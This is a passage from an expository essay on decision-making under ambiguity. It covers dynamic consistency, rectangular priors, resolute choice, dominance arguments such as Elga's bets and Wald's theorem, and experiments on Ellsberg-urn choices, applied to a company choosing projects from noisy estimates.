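Maximum likelihood updating avoids this reversal but creates another. Under this rule, the agent keeps only the distributions that made the news most likely. Here that leaves the urn with no yellow balls, so black has a chance of 2/3 and the agent sticks to the plan. If yellow pays nothing, however, the agent prefers red in advance, because the worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 with red and 0 with black, but switches to black after the same news. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) report in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* that each of the well-known updating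 rules produces a reversal in at least one of these two cases.

### Why the conflict is general

The two trees differ only in what yellow pays. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the remaining choice is the same in both. Consequentialism, as economists use the term, requires a choice to depend only on what can still happen, so an agent who meets this requirement will bet on the same color in both trees. Dynamic consistency requires the plan to match the later choice, so the agent must also plan the same color in both. But Ellsberg's subjects choose red when yellow pays nothing and black when yellow pays, so they can't satisfy both requirements.

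The argument also assumes that the agent values a plan in the tree exactly as it values the bet the plan amounts to. Given that assumption, the two requirements together are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle combined with his way of forming conditional preferences. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi concludes that a model can have any two of dynamic consistency, consequentialism and unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, but not all three.

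### Sunk costs and unwanted information

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009) that this conflict discredits the Ellsberg choices themselves. In their view, anyone tempted by those choices should reconsider after seeing that they lead to this conflict. Siniscalchi's paper is a reply to theirs.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein charge that agents who stay consistent by letting the past influence their choices are sensitive to sunk costs. Suppose that a winning bet on red or black pays 100 dollars, and that yellow also pays 100 dollars, but only if the agent first pays a fee. With a fee of 30 dollars, paying it and planning to bet on black guarantees an average of about 37 dollars (two thirds of 100, minus 30), while refusing and planning to bet on red guarantees about 33, so the agent pays. With a fee of 40 dollars, the agent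 refuses. If the ball then turns out not to be yellow, an agent who keeps to its plan bets on black in the first case and on red in the second, although the two cases now differ only in money already spent.

Siniscalchi answers that the fee only determines which branch the agent enters. If the fee were zero and the two branches were considered separately, the agent would still bet on black in one and red in the other. This correction is fair, but the agent's choice still depends on what yellow would have paid, which is hardly easier to defend.

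The other charge is that an agent who foresees its own reversal will refuse free information. Suppose the agent can bet before or after hearing whether the ball is yellow, and that both available bets, "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", pay 100 dollars if they win. If it bets before, it can take "black or yellow", which has an expected value of 67 dollars in the worst case. If it waits, it knows it will switch to red on hearing that the ball isn't yellow, which leaves it with "red or yellow", worth 33 dollars in the worst case. It would therefore pay up to 33 dollars not to hear the information.

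Siniscalchi denies that this is aversion to information. The two options differ both in what the agent learns and in whether it can commit to betting on black. An agent that could commit in advance would never be worse off for being able to learn more, since it could plan to ignore the news. He constructs a variant in which the news is useful. Without the news, the agent can bet on either "red or yellow" or black alone, so its best worst case is 33 dollars. With the news and the power to commit, it can bet on black if the ball isn't yellow and on yellow if it is, which raises the worst case to 67. If it can't commit, it switches to red as before and its worst case is 33 again, so it loses the entire 33-dollar gain from the news.

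Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated an appeal to commitment. They argue that a smoker who flushes away cigarettes is fighting a physical urge, whereas a model of ambiguity is a mental construct that its user can revise. Siniscalchi replies that the preferences at issue are those that remain after a person has had every chance to reconsider, and that a theorist who still objects is expressing his own taste.

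This reply works for someone who dislikes unknown odds, but it is much weaker for someone who adopts ambiguity aversion to correct for estimation error. If ambiguity aversion makes that person pay to avoid useful data, they have a reason to choose a different correction.

### Rectangular sets of distributions

The most popular repair in applied economics keeps consequentialism and restricts the set of distributions. Epstein and Schneider (2002) proved in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that, under some technical conditions, an agent who follows maxmin at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent updates each distribution in it by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with any other members' probabilities conditional on that news always gives a member of the set. The agent can then compute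 worst cases backwards, one stage at a time, and get the same answer as a single calculation at the start would give.

The urn's set of priors isn't rectangular. The chance of "not yellow" runs from 1/3 to 1, and so does the chance of red given "not yellow", but the urn's composition determines both, so when one is 1, the other is 1/3. Making the set rectangular allows every pairing of values from the two ranges.

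| | Original set | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of red | 1/3 | 1/9 to 1 |
| Worst case for "black or yellow" | 2/3 | 0 |
| Worst case for "red or yellow" | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The agent now plans to bet on red and later does so, which restores consistency. But it no longer makes the Ellsberg choice, and it acts as though it didn't know that 30 of the 90 balls are red. Epstein and Schneider make the same calculation for an urn with between 15 and 45 black balls. The worst-case probability of "black or yellow" drops from 2/3 to 4/9, below the 1/2 for "red or yellow". They concede that dynamic consistency is problematic in this setting.

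They defend the enlarged set by distinguishing the distributions an agent thinks possible from those it uses to evaluate plans, which also reflect backward reasoning. In many problems, the set is rectangular from the start. Suppose a price moves up or down each day, and the agent knows only that the chance of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6 on any day, whatever happened before. Each day's ambiguity is then separate, so a bet on one day can't hedge against the ambiguity of another. Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If the agent learns whether the urn's ball is red, instead of whether it is yellow, the original set is already rectangular.

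Losing the Ellsberg choice only slightly weakens the defence of ambiguity aversion as a correction, because the urn involves no selection among noisy estimates. The extra caution is more worrying. The enlarged set contains distributions that contradict the evidence, and guarding against them means marking options down by more than any estimation error warrants.

### Building smooth values backwards

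The smooth model has a similar recursive form, in which the agent first values each later choice, applying its ambiguity aversion there, and then treats those values as the outcomes of the earlier stage. Suppose the urn holds either no black balls or no yellow ones, with equal probability. Let φ(x) = −e^(−2x) and let a win be worth 1. If the agent judges each bet in a single step, "black or yellow" scores 0.67 and "red or yellow" 0.56, so it makes the Ellsberg choice.

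An agent who works backwards first evaluates the bets as they stand after the news that the ball is not yellow. This news is certain if the urn has no yellow balls and has a chance of 1/3 if it has no black ones, so the probability that the urn has no yellow balls rises to 3/4. Red and black are now equally likely on average, at 1/2 each. But the worst case is a chance of 0 for black and 1/3 for red, and the exponential φ puts the most weight on the lowest values, so red scores 0.44 and black 0.40. Working back to the start from these scores gives 0.59 for planning red and 0.56 for planning black. The agent prefers red both before and after the news, so the recursion has again removed the reversal by removing the Ellsberg choice.

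Hanany and Klibanoff point out that every model that implies backward induction must do this, because under backward induction the value of the choice after "not yellow" doesn't depend on what yellow would have paid. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, characterise when the smooth model can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Their condition is similar to rectangularity.

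### Keeping to the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism instead. Their agent updates only some of its distributions, chosen according to its plan and the alternatives it had. In the tree where yellow pays 100 dollars, the agent planned black, so it can keep the urns in which black is at least as likely as red given "not yellow". The chance of red then runs from 1/3 to 1/2, and black is the better choice because its worst-case chance is 1/2, while red's is 1/3. In the tree where yellow pays nothing, the agent planned red and can keep the urns in which red is at least as likely as black. The chance of red then runs from 1/2 to 1. The agent carries out its plan in both trees, so it still makes both Ellsberg choices.

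A chance of exactly 1/2 belongs to both sets, but Hanany and Klibanoff add a hedge that prevents any single belief from serving for both trees. In this urn, the hedge could be an option to take 60 dollars for certain once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow. The agent's plans don't change, but to choose red over the 60 dollars it must now put the chance of red at 0.6 or more, and to choose black over the 60 dollars it must put the chance of red at 0.4 or less.

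Their version of consistency is also modest, requiring only that the chosen plan remain at least as good as the feasible alternatives that pay the same if the ball is yellow. They prove that no updating rule for maxmin preferences can, in general, also preserve the ranking of the options the agent passed over, or guarantee that a plan that was strictly better in advance stays strictly better.

The drawback is that beliefs no longer depend on evidence alone. Siniscalchi, who otherwise defends ambiguity aversion, finds this troubling. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls, at most 30 black ones, and the rest yellow. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red. Under the most cautious of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the agent then keeps every possible urn in mind after learning "not yellow", and so still faces ambiguity. If yellow pays, betting on black is among the best plans, but an agent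 who adopts it must discard every urn except the one with 30 black balls, which removes the ambiguity. The agent has the same information in both cases but faces ambiguity in only one, even though the literature usually treats ambiguity as depending on the quality of information.

A resolute agent gets the same behavior without adjusting its beliefs. It chooses the best policy at the start and follows it, even where its current beliefs would favor something else. Hanany and Klibanoff place their work in this tradition, which they trace to Edward McClennen and Mark Machina. Resolute choice preserves the Ellsberg choices and removes the reason to avoid information, since the agent can commit to ignoring whatever it learns.

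However, the result can depend on when the agent makes its policy. Suppose a fair coin will determine whether the agent may bet on black or on yellow, and the agent can take 30 dollars instead. Before the toss, a policy of accepting whichever bet comes up has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, which is worth 33 dollars, so a resolute agent accepts. An agent that makes its policy after the toss faces a bet with a worst case of zero, so it takes the 30 dollars, even though the coin carries no information about the urn. (A rectangular set would also lead to refusal, because it would allow the urn to contain no black balls after heads and no yellow ones after tails.) An agent with one policy for its whole life will find many hedges of this kind, and its behavior will look less averse to ambiguity as it finds more of them.

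An agent who can't commit to a plan can use sophisticated choice, which means predicting what it will do later and picking the best plan among those it will actually follow. The agent who refused to hear about the ball did this. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) derives sophisticated choice from a single person's preferences over decision trees, under any model of ambiguity. It therefore doesn't have to be interpreted as a game between a person's successive selves, which is how critics sometimes dismiss it. This makes sophisticated choice coherent, but it doesn't recover the 33 dollars.

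### What the agent expects to learn

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the whole dispute rests on a misstatement of dynamic consistency. An agent plans for the contingencies she expects, but the standard argument takes these from the theorist's decision tree. Hill's example is an investor in a drug company whose trial has three possible results, with the same structure as the urn. Nobody has told her that the company will report only whether the result was bad, so as far as she knows it might report everything or nothing.

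Suppose the agent thinks it may hear "yellow", "not yellow" or nothing at all. After "not yellow" it would prefer red, and after silence it would prefer "black or yellow". Consistency requires it to prefer an option in advance if it would prefer that option in every contingency it expects. Its later preferences differ, so this requirement doesn't apply, and the agent may make the Ellsberg choice in advance without contradiction. Hill calculates this with a 2/3 chance of silence and a chance of between 1/12 and 1/6 of hearing "yellow". The worst-case chances of winning are 0.53 for "black or yellow" and 0.39 for "red or yellow".

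Hill's solution also has a drawback. The set of distributions in his example puts the chance of red anywhere from 0.28 to 0.47, although the agent began with solid evidence that it is 1/3. Hill also proves that if the agent does know exactly which events it will learn about, consistency requires its set to be rectangular. He considers this a better justification for rectangular sets than earlier ones, since an agent whose set isn't rectangular must be expecting something other than the theorist's tree. For a company that has specified in a contract what a pilot will measure and report, Hill's result has the same practical implication as Epstein and Schneider's.

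Hill also argues that an ambiguity-averse agent turns down information only when accepting it would compromise other information the agent expected to receive, so the information offered wasn't free.

### Selection in stages

Shrinkage under a single prior has none of these problems. A plan's average value is the sum, over all possible results, of each result's probability times the posterior mean of the option chosen under the plan after that result. The best plan therefore picks the option with the highest posterior mean after every result, which is also what the company will want to do when the result arrives. For example, suppose the company can retest the weaker, noisier of the two projects from the section on Bayes' rule, which have posterior means of 1.6 and 0.6, with a standard error of 1. It should switch to the weaker project if the retest gives more than 2.85, and that threshold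 is the same before and after the test. The chance of such a result is about 5%. The retest can't lower the average value of the company's choice, and here it raises it by about 0.01.

A lower confidence bound behaves differently. Suppose the company has no prior and one known project worth 1.5. A new project has an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2, so with z = 1 the company considers true values from 1 to 5. It prefers the known project because the lower bound of 1 is below 1.5. A free pilot would give a second, independent estimate with a standard error of 1. If the true value is 1, every plan that sometimes funds the new project averages less than 1.5, so the plan with the best worst case is to ignore the pilot and fund the known project.

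Yet if the pilot also gives 3, the pooled estimate is 3 with a standard error of 0.89. The lower bound rises to 2.1, and the company now wants to fund the new project. It will do so whenever the pilot gives more than about 2.24, which would happen 11% of the time if the true value were 1. A sophisticated company foresees this, calculates that the pilot lowers its worst-case average from 1.5 to about 1.45, and would pay up to 0.05 to avoid running it. Committing to a plan in advance doesn't make the pilot useful, because the best plan is the same whatever the result. This is a serious fault in a rule meant to correct for estimation error, since the pilot would reduce that error.

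A penalty that grows with the number of options causes reversals for a different reason. In the earlier example, the company switches from A to B when it makes a shortlist by striking off 98 hopeless projects, though it has learned nothing about either A or B. A resolute company could prevent this by keeping the penalty it used for the full list. But then two companies with identical shortlists and data would choose differently because one had once looked at 98 bad projects, which resembles the sunk-cost example. The resolute company would also need a rule for which past projects count.

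Plans survive new information much better under maxmin over the prior mean alone. If the company knows τ and knows that m0 lies between m_L and m_H, every posterior mean is lowest at m_L, and further estimates don't change that. In advance, m_L is also the worst case for the plan of always picking the project with the highest posterior mean calculated from m_L. If m0 is higher, the estimates tend to be higher, and the chosen project is worth on average at least the posterior mean calculated from m_L. The company therefore plans and acts like a Bayesian with prior mean m_L at every stage. Making the set of priors rectangular would change nothing, because m_L is still the worst case when m0 can differ between stages.

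This depends on one prior being the worst for every option at every stage. It fails if some options gain when the others are poor, because a plan that mixes the two is then a hedge, like the payment for yellow. For example, an existing product might gain if rival new products are bad. It can also fail if the company narrows its range for m0 as data arrive, because the lowest value left in the range then depends on the results.

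Uncertainty about τ can cause a reversal even with a single project. Let m0 = 0, let τ lie between 0.5 and 2, and suppose the company can drop a project at a cost of 0.4 after seeing an estimate with a standard error of 1. Before the estimate arrives, the worst case is τ = 0.5, which makes the estimate least useful, so the company plans to drop the project only if the estimate is below −2. If the estimate is then −1, the worst case becomes τ = 2, which gives the project a value of −0.8, and the company drops it against its plan. There would be no reversal if the alternative were a known project worth 0.4, because τ = 0.5 would be the worst case at both stages and the company would require an estimate above 2 at each.

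## Dominance: can a cautious rule pick an option that is worse in every state?

A company that abandons its plans or pays to avoid a pilot does badly by its own standards. It would be worse still if caution led it to choose an option that pays less than another in every state, because no view about the probabilities could justify that choice.

One option strictly dominates another if it is better in every state of the world. It weakly dominates the other if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. A series of choices can be dominated even when no single choice in it is, because a different series would have been better in every state.

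### Comparing options state by state

Maxmin never picks a strictly dominated option. If option f gives higher utility than option g in every state, f has the higher expected utility under every distribution, including the one that is worst for f. The lowest expected utility of f is therefore higher than that of g. The same argument works for the smooth model, which averages an increasing function of these expected utilities, and for multiplier preferences, which add a penalty that depends on the distribution but not on the option. Economists call this property monotonicity, and *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) lists all three models among the many that have it.

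A maxmin agent can choose a weakly dominated option. In Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, compare a ticket that pays 100 dollars on red with one that also pays 50 on black. If the urn might hold no black balls, both tickets have a worst-case expected value of about 33 dollars, so a maxmin agent is indifferent between them and may take the first. This happens only because one distribution in the agent's set gives black zero probability. If the urn must hold at least one black ball, the agent prefers the second ticket. Under the smooth model and multiplier preferences, the second ticket ranks higher as long as the agent gives black any probability on average.

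A company that uses lower confidence bounds can have the same problem. Suppose two projects are identical except that one includes a free right to expand if the true value exceeds the estimate. The worst case is at the bottom of the interval, where the right is worthless, so both projects score V − zσ. The company can fix this by breaking ties in favour of the dominant option. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, the philosopher Jake Chandler calls such a stipulation somewhat ad hoc, but he also doubts that rationality requires avoiding weakly dominated options.

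### Subtracting a standard deviation

Some cautious formulas don't even rule out strictly dominated options. Suppose a project costs nothing, and a company thinks it has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing. Its mean value is 1 and its standard deviation is 9.95, so a rule that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean scores it at −8.95. Doing nothing scores 0, so under this rule the company turns down a project that can't lose money. If the project also pays 0.01 whatever happens, it strictly dominates doing nothing, but it scores −8.94 and the rule still rejects it.

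The rule fails because good surprises raise the standard deviation just as bad ones do. Raising the prize from 100 to 1,000 lowers the score to −89.5. In general, a free chance p of a prize scores below zero whenever p is less than z²/(1 + z²). That threshold is 50% for z = 1 and 80% for z = 2, and the rule rejects some free chances for any positive z.

The smooth and multiplier models seem to have the same fault, since they give the score V − θσ²/2 when errors are normal. With θ = 0.1, that formula scores the free project at −3.95. But the formula holds only for normal distributions. The score that the models actually assign is

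−(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θμ)]

which is 0.10 for this project. Since e^(−θμ) falls as μ rises, increasing the value in any state can't lower the score, and the score is never below the lowest possible value.

The difference does not show up with normal distributions because they rarely allow dominance. If two projects' values are jointly normal, the difference between them is also normal, and a normal quantity with any spread is sometimes negative. One project can therefore dominate the other only if it is better by a constant amount. The standard deviations are then equal, so subtracting them does not change which project ranks higher.

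A lower confidence bound is a true maxmin score only if every value in the interval is possible. For example, suppose a product pays 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If 1 of 100 trials has succeeded, the product's estimated value is 1, with a standard error of 0.995. Subtracting two standard errors gives −0.99, which would require a negative chance of success. Cutting the interval off at zero removes these impossible values.

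The company can also go wrong by ignoring what it knows about how its options are related. Suppose a project has an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1, and the company can include a free add-on that can't lose money. It estimates the add-on's value at 3 with a standard error of 4. If the errors are independent, the combined project has an estimate of 13 with a standard error of 4.1. Subtracting one standard error gives 8.9 with the add-on and 9.0 without it, so the company declines the add-on. The separate intervals for the two versions include cases in which the add-on loses money, which the company knows is impossible. The company makes the same mistake with shrinkage if it applies the formula to each version separately. With m0 = 0 and τ = 3, the scores are 4.5 with the add-on and 9.0 without it. With either method, the company can avoid the error by excluding the impossible cases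 from its set of distributions or from its prior.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Monotonicity applies to one choice at a time. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 0.4 and 0.6. It can buy one ticket for 0.49 that pays 1 if it rains, and another for 0.49 that pays 1 if it doesn't. Each ticket loses 0.09 on average in the worst case, so a maxmin agent that judges them separately refuses both. Buying both would have cost 0.98 and paid 1, for a certain gain of 0.02. An expected utility maximiser always buys at least one, because rain and no rain can't both have a probability below 0.49.

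Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) uses a pair of bets like this to argue that a perfectly rational person must have precise probabilities. Bet A loses 10 dollars if some proposition H is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 dollars if H is true and loses 10 if it is false, so taking both guarantees 5 dollars. The bettor cares only about money, knows that B will be offered immediately after A, and will not change their mind about H in between. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational bettor takes at least one of the bets. He admits that he has no further argument for this and invites the reader to imagine someone who refuses both.

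Elga then considers how people with imprecise probabilities might avoid refusing both bets. If their range for H is 10% to 80%, they could bet as if the probability were the midpoint. A ticket that pays 100 dollars if H is true would then be worth exactly 45 dollars to them. He thinks this defeats the purpose of imprecise probabilities, since evidence too vague to support an exact probability shouldn't support an exact price either.

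Refusing A might also narrow the bettor's range to between 60% and 80%, which would make B attractive. But by the same logic, deciding to wear a rain poncho would make someone confident that it will rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. The bettor could instead plan to take B if they refuse A, as a resolute agent would. Elga objects that B has the same consequences whether or not the bettor was offered A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently. He makes the same objection to a rule that forbids refusing both bets but allows refusing either one.

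However, Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maxmin escapes his argument. A maxmin bettor who has taken A will also take B, because B turns a possible loss of 10 dollars into a certain gain of 5. If they are very unsure about H and refuse A, they will also refuse B and gain nothing. Because they foresee that taking A leads to a certain gain and refusing it leads to none, they take both. By the same reasoning, the agent in the rain example buys both tickets if it knows that both will be offered.

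Chandler proves that a maxmin bettor takes at least one of Elga's bets, whatever range of probabilities they assign to H. The proof assumes that the bettor expects to choose rationally at the second bet, remember the first and keep the same beliefs. Some other rules for imprecise probabilities don't guarantee this. For example, the rule that permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set still permits refusing both bets.

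This defence of maxmin requires the bettor to know that the second bet is coming. If they don't, they may refuse both bets. That is a less serious failure, because they never had a choice between taking both and taking neither. But companies often judge projects without knowing what will come next. A company might reject one project that pays off if fuel prices rise, and later reject another that pays off if they fall, although the two together were certain to make money.

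Judging projects separately can be costly even when no combination is certain to make a profit. Suppose 100 projects each have an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 2, the errors are independent, and the company hasn't selected the projects for their high estimates. Subtracting one standard error from each estimate gives −1, so the company rejects every project. But their total has an estimate of 100 with a standard error of 20, so subtracting one standard error from the total gives 80. A cautious company should therefore apply a single penalty to the total of everything it takes on. It also needs to use the ellipsoid described earlier as its set of distributions, instead of separate intervals.

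### Raiffa's coin

In 1961, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued that a person facing Ellsberg's choices could remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) uses a version with two urns. One holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in an unknown proportion. The person can bet on white from the first urn, or pick either green or yellow to bet on from the second. Betting on white wins 49% of the time, and an ambiguity-averse person may prefer it.

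Now the person tosses a fair coin and bets on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If g of the 100 balls are green, the chance of winning is

½ × g/100 + ½ × (100 − g)/100 = ½

This is better than 49% whatever g is, so the coin strictly dominates betting on white, although neither green nor yellow does so alone.

According to Kuzmics and colleagues, this argument requires the person to think of using a coin, understand why it helps, have a fair coin, and be able to commit to the result. Commitment may be the hardest part, because once the coin has landed the hedge is gone and the person would rather switch to white or toss again, as in the previous section's coin example. The standard ambiguity models allow the person to choose white if the experimenter doesn't offer the coin bet, but not if the experimenter offers it as an option and carries it out.

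The order of events also matters. According to *Randomize at your own Risk*, arguments that a coin provides a complete hedge assume that people consider the bets together and that the uncertainty resolves before the coin toss. A person who thinks of the urn first sees a 50% chance of winning for every possible mixture of balls, but if they think of the coin first, the chance of winning is unknown after either heads or tails, so the coin doesn't seem to help.

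The smooth model can represent both ways of thinking. Suppose the second urn is equally likely to be all green or all yellow, and φ(x) = −e^(−2x). If the person averages over the coin before applying φ, the coin scores 0.50. If they apply φ to each color bet and then average, the coin scores 0.28, the same as a bet on green. White scores 0.49, so they choose the coin in the first case and white in the second.

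### Wald's complete class theorem

In any finite decision problem, no prior makes a choice optimal exactly when some randomised choice strictly dominates it. This is a version of the complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s and David Pearce later proved for games.

One direction of the proof is easy. If a randomised choice is better than an option in every state, it is better on average under every prior. For each prior, at least one of the options it randomises over must then also be better on average than the original, so no prior makes the original best.

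For the converse, we can plot each option as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in each state. Randomising between options adds all the points between them, which makes the set convex. If no point in the set is higher than a given option in every coordinate, a plane through that option separates the set from all points that are higher than it in every coordinate. The plane's equation gives each state a non-negative weight. Scaled to sum to one, these weights form a prior under which the option is best.

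*A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) proves a version for infinitely many states. This version requires a compact set of states (closed and bounded, if the states are numbers) and bounded, continuous payoffs.

In the company's problem, a state is a full list of true values, and the options are rules, each of which picks a project for every possible set of estimates. A rule's payoff in a state is the true value of the project it picks, averaged over the estimation errors. If true values have no upper or lower limit, the undominated rules may include limits of Bayesian rules as well as Bayesian rules. For example, ranking projects by their raw estimates is the limit of ranking them by shrunken estimates as τ goes to infinity.

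Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, applies Wald's theorem to ambiguity aversion. A person who makes decisions in Wald's way may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but "always chooses as if she was a subjective expected utility maximizer". This holds even if she follows Wald's own worst-case rule, but in every case she must be able to randomise and commit to the result.

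Without randomisation, ambiguity aversion allows choices that no prior supports. Battigalli and colleagues give an example with two states. One option pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, another does the reverse, and a safe option pays 1/3 in both. An expected utility maximiser never takes the safe option, because under any prior one of the others has an expected payoff of at least 1/2. In the smooth model with φ(x) = x^(1/θ), a person who thinks the two states equally likely is willing to take it once θ reaches about 1.58. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two options would give an expected payoff of 1/2 in either state.

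They prove that in the smooth model, greater ambiguity aversion never reduces the set of options that are best under some belief and sometimes enlarges it. Maxmin doesn't fit this pattern. Suppose a fourth option pays 2/7 in the first state and 6/7 in the second. It is best for an expected utility maximiser who thinks the states equally likely, so for any degree of smooth ambiguity aversion, some belief supports it. A maxmin agent that allows any probabilities for the two states takes the safe option instead, giving up 0.52 in the second state to gain 0.05 in the first.

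### Committing to a policy

Sometimes the uncertainty in the problem can serve the same purpose as the coin. In an example from Greinecker and Kuzmics, an asset will be worth either −1 or 1, and a maxmin trader can buy or sell up to one unit. The trader thinks the chance that it will be worth 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4, so its expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the trader already knows the price, they buy at −0.5 or below, sell at 0.5 or above, and don't trade in between.

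Now suppose the trader must leave instructions before knowing the price, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and is unrelated to the asset's value. The cautious instruction is not to trade at middling prices. An alternative is to buy at any price below 0 and sell at any price above 0. This adds purchases at an average price of −0.25 and sales at an average price of 0.25, each a quarter of the time. Together these extra trades raise the average profit by 0.125 whether the asset turns out to be worth −1 or 1. The alternative therefore strictly dominates the cautious instruction, and the trader doesn't need to randomise.

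Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version of this. If traders can leave such instructions, any instruction that an ambiguity-averse trader might choose is also best for some expected utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk. In models that use a set of distributions, as maxmin does, the maximiser's belief can come from that set as long as the set is closed and convex.

The result depends on what the trader thinks prices reveal about value. If any relationship between price and value is possible, refusing to trade can be undominated. It is optimal for an expected utility maximiser who believes that the asset's expected value always equals its price, and so expects no trade to be profitable.

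### The prior behind a penalty

If every undominated correction is best under some prior, or is a limit of such corrections, then ambiguity aversion may be an indirect way of choosing a prior. A company can work out which prior would justify its penalty and then ask whether it believes that prior.

For the smooth model's penalty of θσ²/2, take a normal prior with mean −θτ²/2 and standard deviation τ. Shrinkage towards this mean lowers an estimate V by

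σ²(V + θτ²/2)/(τ² + σ²)

which approaches θσ²/2 as τ grows. With θ = 2 and τ = 10, the prior mean is −100. An estimate of 5 with a standard error of 2 then has a posterior mean of 0.96, almost the same as its penalised score of 1. The company is scoring its projects as if a typical one were worth about −100, give or take 10. Other priors can produce similar scores over a limited range, as the exponential one did for precise estimates. But if the company's records show that typical projects are worth about zero, it has good reason to use those records instead of the penalty.

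The prior mean that matches the maxmin penalty, zσ, is −zτ²/σ, which depends on how well the company has studied the project. With z = 1 and τ = 100, it is −10,000 for a project with a standard error of 1 and −2,500 for one with a standard error of 4. To justify these scores, the company would have to believe that its well-studied projects come from a worse group than its poorly studied ones.

The choice between the two projects is easier to justify than the scores. Only the difference between the penalties affects the choice, so the company could make the same choice by leaving the precise estimate alone and lowering the noisy one by 3. That fits a belief that poorly studied projects tend to be worse, which is sometimes reasonable. A penalty that grows with the number of options fits a belief that poorly studied projects on long lists are worse than those on short ones, so dominance doesn't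 rule out menu dependence.

A plan that no other plan dominates can still ignore good evidence. In the previous section, maxmin led a company to keep a known project whatever a free pilot showed about a new one. No other plan dominates this one, because it is best for someone already certain that the new project is worth exactly 1. That is the lowest value the company considers, and its own estimate is 3.

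## What experiments with people show

Few people who avoid unknown odds have worked out a penalty or a prior. If their ambiguity aversion corrects for selection, they probably acquired it as a habit, from experience with options that turned out worse than they looked. Several economists think the aversion is roughly this kind of habit, but that it comes from dealing with people who know more.

### Bets against someone who knows more

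In the earlier tennis example, a Bayesian turns down a bet because the bookmaker may know more. *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* (Morris, 1997) analyses bets in which each side may know something the other doesn't. In one example, two people consider an even-money bet on whether a Republican will win an election. The first initially puts the chance at 75% and the second at 25%. Each then privately sees a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher if the Republican is going to win.

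If the first person sees 0.25, the chance is exactly 50% on their own evidence. But the second person will accept the bet only after seeing 0.5 or less. Allowing for that lowers the chance to 25%, and the first person should refuse unless their own number is at least 0.5. If their opinions had been closer, with the first person's initial odds no more than four times the second's, the two would never bet.

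Morris grants that this reasoning doesn't justify the usual choices at Ellsberg's urn. The experimenter may know what the urn holds, but offers bets on every color, so the offer reveals nothing. Morris suggests that people follow a sensible rule about offers from others and keep following it in the rare cases where it doesn't apply. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, the critics of ambiguity aversion from the section on dynamic consistency, also argue that people form habits in a world where others can manipulate the odds, and misapply them in the laboratory. In a more favorable version of the idea, ambiguity aversion is a useful rule of thumb for agents with limited reasoning power, especially where others profit from their losses, though a fully rational agent would have no use for it.

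An informed opponent and a noisy estimate can both make an option worse than it looks, but they call for different corrections. One offer from an opponent is enough to create a selection problem, because the opponent chose to make it. When a company chooses among options using noisy estimates, its own choice creates the problem, which grows with the number of options. Better information reduces the correction for noise, but Morris finds that under natural conditions it makes a bettor more cautious, because opponents who know the bettor is better informed accept only when their own evidence is stronger.

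Caution towards an opponent can make someone reject a better price. In another of Morris's examples, a person with discouraging evidence will buy a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens at prices between 0.67 and 0.71, but not between 0.56 and 0.67, because at those lower prices the opponent sells only if their evidence is discouraging too. A buyer who relied on a lower confidence bound would never refuse a ticket because its price had fallen.

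The two sources of selection, noisy estimates and other people's knowledge, are closest in Morris's remarks on new projects. If a company is considering a project nobody else has tried, others may have considered it and valued it less. The company that values a project most has probably overestimated it, so a habit of avoiding untried projects would correct for both sources.

### How strong the aversion is

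A review by Oechssler and Roomets, cited in *What I Disbelieve* (2026), found that slightly over half of the subjects in 40 experiments with Ellsberg's urn were ambiguity averse. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve measured the strength of the aversion using decks of cards in which subjects knew how many cards were red, but knew only that the others were black or white. They varied the share of red to estimate the share at which each subject was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, and the share at which the subject was indifferent between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white".

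Someone who thinks black and white equally likely is indifferent at one third in both cases. A maxmin agent who allows for every mixture is indifferent at zero in the first case and at one half in the second. About a third of the observations were close to one third on both measures. Treating the colors as equally likely predicted the choices better than any other rule Binmore and colleagues tested, and maxmin predicted them very badly. In their best-fitting model, people had a baseline preference close to equal odds, which they followed 90% of the time when it favored the cautious answer and 80% of the time when it favored the other.

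This result is modest partly because Binmore and colleagues counted an observation as strongly averse only if it showed caution in both comparisons. By the first comparison alone, between 53% and 73% of the observations would have counted, depending on the version of the experiment. They suspect that some people notice the ambiguity more easily in a bet on one color than in a bet on two. If so, the aversion depends partly on how noticeable the ambiguity is, which is unrelated to estimation error.

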